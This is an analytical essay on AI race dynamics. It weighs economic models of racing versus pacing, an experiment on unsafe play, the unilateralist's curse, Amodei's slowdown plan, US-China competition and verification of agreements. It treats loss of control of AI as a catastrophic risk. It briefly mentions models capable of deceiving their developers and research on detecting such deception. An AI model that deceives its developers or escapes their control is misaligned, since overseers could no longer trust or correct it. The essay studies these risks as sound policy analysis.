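*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a more hopeful model. Two firms can change their speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible whenever the more capable firm is ahead of what safety research can handle. Pausing doesn't remove the risk from existing models, but it gives safety research time to catch up. A disaster would end both firms' profits, so each has a selfish reason to avoid it.

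Suppose both firms' profits grow by 20% a year when both race, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Pacing at the speed of safety research would cut their growth to 10%. If the risk from racing is equivalent to a constant hazard of more than 10% a year, both firms would make more by pacing together than by racing forever.

At low levels of risk the firms always race, and at high levels racing stops being stable. In between, they may race or pace, depending largely on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain.

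In the pacing outcome of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind still races until it catches up, while the leader stops at a distance it considers acceptable. The model is of companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think its results might also apply to the United States and China. So if China keeps going at full speed while it is behind, that isn't good evidence that it would refuse to pace at the frontier.

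They also found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information makes races more dangerous, but teams in their older model choose their level of safety once and can't react later. Real developers can react, so openness is probably more helpful than the older model implies.

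With a third firm, restraint would be more fragile. The risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends only on the most capable firm, so if two firms showed restraint and a third ignored the danger, the third would expose all three to it.

### Would one company's restraint spread?

Economists disagree about how rivals would respond if one company slowed down. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good on average, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that firms can invest as fast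 as possible despite expecting a loss.

If one company credibly committed to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. The economists also found that restricting resources can backfire when there are few competitors, because a firm with more resources may spend enough of the extra on safety to reduce the danger.

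Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less optimistic about voluntary restraint. He models the period between Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top experts. Each company risks a catastrophe that would destroy the value of all of them, but it alone gains the better chance of winning that comes from moving faster. His calculations give:

| Competing companies | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
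|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number, under the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the figures in the three-company row, 18 months and 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and adjusted his model until it reproduced them. If he starts from 25% instead, a common rule reduces the risk by 21 percentage points rather than 69. For the table, he also assumed that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. When he let each new company add its own danger, companies sometimes raced less hard, but total risk still rose in all the cases he calculated.

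If one of the three companies slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut their research from 50% of their compute to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve.

Restraint is also less likely to spread when there are more competitors. Gan distinguishes between the prize, which only the winner gets, and the value that every company keeps as long as there is no catastrophe. When one company slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times that value, where N is the number of companies. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With two companies, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize has to be more than three times that value, and with five, more than 15 times.

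Gan also applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that five American AI developers and the chip company Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development. In his model, each company therefore has the same reason to race as before, though better safety work could still lower the risk.

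In Gan's model, publishing every discovery immediately would slow the companies as much as a common rule would, because none of them could get ahead. But the model covers only accidents and loss of control, not criminals who use what the companies publish. It also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published discoveries too.

### How people behave in a race

There is little experimental evidence on this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played an online game in pairs. In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

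The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units. A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything, and the risk rose with the share of unsafe choices. For a player who always chose unsafe development, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers found no significant difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, although they had predicted safer play at 90%. People's general willingness to take risks, measured before the game, did not predict their choices either.

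In analyses that the researchers hadn't planned, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Suppose two players were level and had both just played safely. If one had played unsafely instead, the other's odds of choosing unsafe development next would have been about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high, enough to turn an even chance into about 65%.

The evidence for the result in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis ignored players' first choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction.

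If people cut corners when they fall behind, more competitors would make this more common, since four companies in a five-company race are behind. The experiment didn't test this, because every race had two players. The players also risked only their own winnings and were not running AI companies. The experiment is moderate evidence that unsafe behaviour provokes more unsafe behaviour, but weak evidence on whether falling behind makes people cut corners.

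### When the least cautious decide

Some actions happen if even one actor chooses to take them. If ten companies have a dangerous model and nine keep it private, the tenth can still publish its weights. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this is a problem even when everyone means well. Each actor estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and some estimates are too optimistic. If everyone acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic actor determines what happens, so the group acts more often than it should.

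*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

If each of n actors has an independent probability q of wrongly going ahead, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 10%, the total risk is 10% for one actor, 41% for five and 88% for 20. Suppose there are six developers, one of them American, and each has a 10% chance of publishing a model that helps people make biological weapons. The total risk is 47%. If the American company never publishes such a model, the risk falls only to 41%. If it builds the model first, the other five can still publish theirs later, so the risk is at least 41% unless the company's lead lets it stop them or prepare defences. With a single rival, the same restraint would cut the risk from 19% to 10%.

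The formula exaggerates the danger if the actors' decisions aren't independent. AI developers read the same research and copy each other's practices, so they may all be careful or all make the same mistake. Governments can also decide for many companies at once. If the US and Chinese governments each controlled what their own companies published, there would be far fewer independent decisions, and one agreement might cover most of the frontier. But the Chinese government has so far let Chinese companies publish their strongest models.

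*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that acting without everyone's consent has often turned out well. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history doesn't support their proposal that individuals should defer more to the group. This is a fair objection to a general rule against acting alone, but it is less convincing for releasing the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall them if whoever released them was too optimistic.

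### How many rivals can there be?

The main reply to these worries is that very few actors have the resources to compete. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China hold about 90% of the world's advanced AI chips, and a single training run may soon cost $25 billion or more. A third state would struggle to get the chips and pay for the training. Since a decisive military advantage requires staying at the frontier, treating China as the only rival state that could gain one is a reasonable simplification.

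For dangers that begin at a fixed level of capability, the cost of compute delays additional rivals more than it rules them out, because reaching a given level gets cheaper. If better algorithms triple the effect of each chip every year, a model that costs $25 billion to train today would cost about $2.8 billion in two years and $0.9 billion in three, even if chips got no cheaper. Many more companies and governments could afford to train it then.

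Once a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, anyone with enough chips to run it can use it without paying to train one.

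## Does a rival's unsafe project justify racing?

A careless rival justifies racing only if slowing down would make the rival much more likely to take the lead, and if its lead would do much more harm than racing. The argument for racing is weaker for people who fear that the rival would lose control of its AI than for people who fear what the rival would do after winning, because a project in second place can lose control too.

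### The case for racing

The American government treats AI as a contest to win. Its AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump played down Amodei's call for pacing by saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Trump didn't explain what the winner would get. Anthropic says more about this in *2028*, its policy paper on competition with China. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to do their surveillance and policing, which has limited how much they could repress, and Anthropic argues that AI could remove that limit. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition systematically, and says that China's exports of such technology have helped other autocrats stifle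 dissent.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that being authoritarian is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't make the country a threat to others. It notes that Amodei expects the Chinese people to suffer most from AI-enabled repression. This answers part of the argument well, because China can use AI on its own citizens without leading the world, and faster American progress wouldn't stop that. But the reply doesn't address the exports or Anthropic's claim that China uses AI to hack foreign companies and governments.

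The military argument depends more directly on who is ahead. Anthropic says the Chinese military is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. If a Chinese company had built Mythos Preview first, the Chinese state could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Because an American company built it first, Firefox's developers had early access and fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Situational Awareness goes much further and predicts that superintelligence could locate even the quietest nuclear submarines, which would let its owner destroy an enemy's nuclear deterrent before the enemy could use it.

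Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. He also asks why anyone should assume that America would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories and alliances irrelevant. This is a strong objection to predictions about superintelligence, but it is weaker against the Firefox example, where a lead of a few months in one skill was enough to be useful.

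The last argument is that a leader who is well ahead has time to be careful. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks America could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by putting extra work into alignment at the most dangerous time. Anthropic similarly argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them.

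Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work. Aschenbrenner wanted America to use its lead to set up an international safety regime, so he had to assume that China wouldn't attack first and would then accept American terms. He also assumed that the American government would want to use its lead for safety, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the Trump administration. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has also named the concentration of power in one person or company as one of two major risks.

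Still, a lead can be useful without a broad agreement with China. American companies could agree among themselves to spend three months of it on testing and repairs. But they would have to be willing to use the time that way, and a government that says the main thing is to win may never let them.

### Amodei's middle position

Amodei wants to use some, but not all, of the lead for safety. Under the pacing he describes, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He says this doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

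His plan has three steps. First, each company would give evaluators such as METR the kind of access its employees have, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Anthropic has committed to this whatever its competitors do. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would require their governments' help. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

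Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. Those models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

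Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asks the American government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, and to act against smugglers and against data centres abroad that give Chinese companies remote access. Amodei asks for this in his essay because he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.

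Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells frontier AI, so this plan would serve its interests in some ways. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei proposed slowing the commercial race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slowed every company equally could help Anthropic keep its lead, and chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but he questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

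Pacing would also delay products that Anthropic wants to sell, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the proposal. Outsiders can check parts of the argument, such as the size of the American lead. They have more reason to be wary of Anthropic's judgement about how much slowing down is safe, because that judgement is harder to check and worth a lot of money to the company.

### The case against racing

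Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is bad even for the country most likely to win. By racing they mean acting mainly to get artificial general intelligence before anyone else, which involves refusing to slow oneself down and trying to slow competitors. They set out the choice as a matrix of payoffs. This table shows what one country gets, first on the view they attribute to supporters of racing and then in their own final version:

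| Outcome | Supporters of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the supporters' view, racing scores higher whatever the rival does, with 4 rather than 3 in one case and 2 rather than 0 in the other. In the final version, a country does best by matching its rival, whether the rival races or holds back.

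Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower payoff to both sides racing than supporters of racing do, because they think those supporters underestimate the danger. They also lower the payoff for racing alone, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, and raise the payoff for mutual restraint, because cooperation and deterrence could reduce the risks.

The last change matters most. With only the first two, a country would still never do worse by racing than by holding back. The argument against racing therefore depends on cooperation bringing real benefits, and on the rival being reasonably likely to join in. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the final payoffs favour restraint when

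5p > 3p + (1 − p), which means p > 1/3

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the specific numbers, and this limit is sensitive to them. If being the only one to hold back were worth −5 instead of 0, p would have to be above 75%.

Their most distinctive argument is that racing undermines the safety research it relies on. They use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range that safety research can handle. Much of this research consists of tests that warn a developer when it is about to leave the safe range. The warning is of little use if the race keeps the developer from stopping.

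Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as much time to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs powerful models, both to study and to help with the work. If AI also doubled the speed of safety research, researchers could do as much in half the time. But companies in a close race have a strong reason to use their AI to improve capabilities instead. Some of the work is also passing laws, negotiating agreements and adapting institutions, which better models can't speed up nearly as much.

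Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race would gain the dominance it expects. A small lead may not be enough, and a country falling far behind could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. Rapid self-improvement might create a large lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control. Anthropic also writes that the word "race" gives the false impression of a finish line, and expects a continuing contest instead.

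The most important objection is that China might race no matter what America does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case. If China were certain to race, their payoffs would favour racing by 1 to 0, though they suspect that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. They think it unrealistic to treat any country as certain to race, and argue that racing makes a country's rivals more likely to race. Their paper is a good answer to people who assume that China's choice is fixed, but it doesn't show how much American restraint would change that choice.

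### Could racing start a war?

Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of an AI race. America could lose, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether.

A race could lead to war by encouraging states to hand nuclear decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" launch system. Governments can't measure a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, so both sides in a crisis might expect to win. A state that feared permanent domination might attack its rival's data centres. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan and its chip factories.

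Rendall and colleagues also give the best reply to this argument. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country starting a nuclear war to stop what looks like harmless computing. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Slowing down would reduce this danger only if the other side could see the slowdown.

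Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is racing at all, quoting Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier conclusion that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *When the chips are down* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues examine technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues cite that paper to argue that racing also makes cooperation on safety research harder and encourages secrecy.

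Companies have promoted the idea. Transformer reports that the day after he attended Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that told the president "America Must Win the AI War".

People who profit from an argument may still be right. Even if Beijing has no plan to build superintelligence first, Chinese companies competing with each other for customers could build a dangerous model. The evidence that China isn't racing therefore reduces the fear of deliberate domination more than the fear of an accident.

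### A break-even calculation

Much of this disagreement comes down to a few probabilities. Let a catastrophe have probability a if the leader races, b if the rival overtakes it, and c if the leader slows down and stays ahead, where c is lower than both a and b. Let q be the chance that the rival overtakes a leader that slows down. The risk from slowing down is then

qb + (1 − q)c

which is lower than the risk from racing when

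q < (a − c)/(b − c)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, while slowing down carries a 40% risk if the rival overtakes and a 10% risk if it does not. Slowing down is then safer if the chance of being overtaken is below about 33%. If that chance is 20%, slowing down carries a 16% overall risk. If it is 50%, the overall risk is 25%, and racing is safer.

The result depends heavily on what people do with the extra time. If slowing down reduced the risk only from 20% to 18%, the limit would fall from 33% to 9%. A very short slowdown would barely increase the rival's chances, but it would also achieve little. Amodei's position makes sense if there is a slowdown long enough to improve safety a lot and short enough to keep q low.

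So far the example counts only catastrophes. Many supporters of racing would also hate a world that China dominated without any accident. If h is how bad they consider that world compared with a catastrophe, b becomes b + (1 − b)h:

| How bad is a rival's victory without a catastrophe? | Adjusted b | Slowing down is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 40% | 33% |
| A quarter as bad as a catastrophe | 55% | 22% |
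| Half as bad | 70% | 17% |
| Just as bad | 100% | 11% |

The last row is close to the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red". Even someone who held that view should prefer to slow down if the chance of being overtaken were below 11%.

Racing doesn't guarantee victory either. If the rival had a 10% chance of overtaking a leader that raced, the limit would rise from 33% to 40% in the first row and from 17% to 25% in the third. People who argue for racing should ask how much a slowdown adds to the chance of losing, but they often assume that racing guarantees victory.

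### A rival that wins and a rival that loses control

In the example, the rival is harmless if it stays behind. That assumption is reasonable if the danger is that China would use superior AI to coerce other countries. But a careless Chinese company could still lose control of its system after an American company had reached the same level.

Suppose a rival in second place would cause a catastrophe in 20% of cases. The total risk then rises from 20% to 36% if the leader races, and from 10% to 28% if it slows down and stays ahead. The risk stays at 40% if the rival overtakes, because that figure already includes the rival's accidents. Slowing down is now better if q is below 8/12, or 67%, twice the original limit.

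So the more someone worries about a careless rival losing control of its AI, the less they gain by beating it. The exception is when the leader uses its advantage to protect everyone, for instance by fixing vulnerable software or stopping the rival's project. That would bring the limit back towards 33%.

*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes how people's views on racing depend on what they expect from AI. People who expect gradual economic and military gains see even more reason to race. Those who think advanced AI will be very hard to control believe the winner would kill everyone, including themselves.

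The two fears also support different policies:

| Policy | If the rival is dangerous because it wins | If the rival is dangerous because it loses control |
|---|---|---|
| Faster development | Helps if the leader can use its advantage | Helps little, and adds the leader's own risk |
| Better security against theft | Protects the lead | Keeps powerful models away from a careless project |
| Export controls | Protect the lead | Delay an accident, but don't prevent it |
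| Sharing safety research | May help a competitor | Makes the rival's systems safer |
| A verified agreement | Needs very strict checks, because a cheat might win | Can work with weaker checks, because a cheat endangers itself |

Better security is the easiest policy to support, since it makes sense on either view and whether America races or slows down.

Export controls are also useful on both views, but for different lengths of time. Someone who fears a Chinese victory wants them to last as long as the competition does, while someone who fears an accident needs them only until researchers have found ways to make the systems safe and China has adopted those methods. Without both steps, the controls would only delay the accident.

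People disagree most about sharing safety research. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues want America to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, America told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Unlike these devices, however, AI alignment also improves commercial products. America could start with the research that has the least commercial value, such as methods for detecting whether a model is deceiving its developers.

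Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a more aggressive option, in which states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence, with cyberattacks first and missiles as a last resort. In principle, this could stop both a rival that would win the race and one that would lose control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time, but they doubt it could last. Better algorithms would eventually let developers manage without huge data centres, which are the easiest targets. And if projects became too secure to sabotage by other means, only missiles would be left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't know whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

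### How large a lead would be enough?

If a country can safely slow down only when its lead is large enough, someone has to decide how large that is. Qian got no clear answer in Washington, but concludes from American policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Amodei writes that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible. If a larger lead is always better, a country will never reach the point where it should give up some of its lead by slowing down. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

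Amodei's own figures allow a rough answer. He would like an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels. Suppose that America would reach such a level in 12 months at its present speed, and wants to delay this by D months without letting China get there first. If China progresses at a constant fraction v of America's present speed, America needs a lead of at least

v(12 + D) − 12

months:

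| Extra time wanted | Lead needed if China continues at full speed | Lead needed if China drops to three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 15 months |

If China kept going at full speed, America would need a lead of 12 to 24 months to delay for a year or two without falling behind. Anthropic hopes America could have a lead of that size by 2028. America's present lead of about seven months would allow a delay of seven months, or about 13 if China slowed to three-quarters speed. A cautious government would want a larger lead than these figures require, since the lead is hard to measure.

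However, a lead in general capability may be the wrong thing to measure. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country should lead on, by how much and for how long. The answers depend on what the lead is for. To protect software, defenders need early access long enough to find and fix the worst flaws. To prevent military domination, America has to stay close enough to China that neither can overpower the other, which may not require a lead. To dominate China, it would need an enormous lead, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any country could get one.

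Qian thinks the main obstacle is psychological. She argues that people in Washington mistake China's ambitions for achievements, and its electricity or talent for useful capabilities, so evidence that China is behind doesn't reassure them. Their unease also has a more reasonable explanation. If estimates of the lead range from four to nine months and a theft could wipe it out, it makes sense to want more than the minimum lead.

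But wanting a margin is different from wanting an unlimited lead. In the break-even example, the lead matters only because it lowers the chance of being overtaken. Someone who considers a Chinese victory half as bad as a catastrophe should accept a slowdown once that chance is below 17%. A longer lead might allow a longer slowdown, but that is no reason to delay the first one.

### How China has responded

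Chinese officials and state media have mostly attacked the proposals in Amodei's essay that would hold China back. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. A top security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, The Korea Times reports.

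These statements neither reject nor accept developing AI more slowly, so they leave open whether China would agree to slow down if the offer came without tighter chip controls. Amodei wants China to join a global slowdown eventually, but he also wants to keep China as far behind as possible. Beijing could see this as a request to accept second place.

Anthropic replies that talks with China are most likely to succeed when America has a large advantage. This is plausible, because a country that can't win a race has more to gain from ending it. But China would also have to believe America would keep the agreement. America could offer to relax some chip controls in return for limits that both sides can check, though this would shrink the lead Amodei's plan relies on.

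Some calls for a slowdown already depend on China taking part. Astral Codex Ten notes that Pause AI, a campaign group that wants AI development to stop, is primarily asking for an international treaty that China would also sign. Saying that China would carry on is therefore a poor reply to Pause AI, unless one also argues that China would refuse to sign or would cheat.

Cheating is a serious problem. Inspectors can monitor huge data centres fairly easily, but better algorithms may let a secret project use less hardware, and inspections could reveal commercial or military secrets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also found few concrete proposals for punishing a country that broke an agreement, beyond measures such as severe economic sanctions. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a group of democracies can't manage the risk alone. It recommends that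 the United Nations start work on verification before the next big advance, drawing on decades of arms control between countries that didn't trust each other.

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, met later in September. Afterwards the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue with China on advanced AI, according to Axios. Neither limits how fast anyone develops AI, but the channel could help each government learn when the other's systems have gone wrong.
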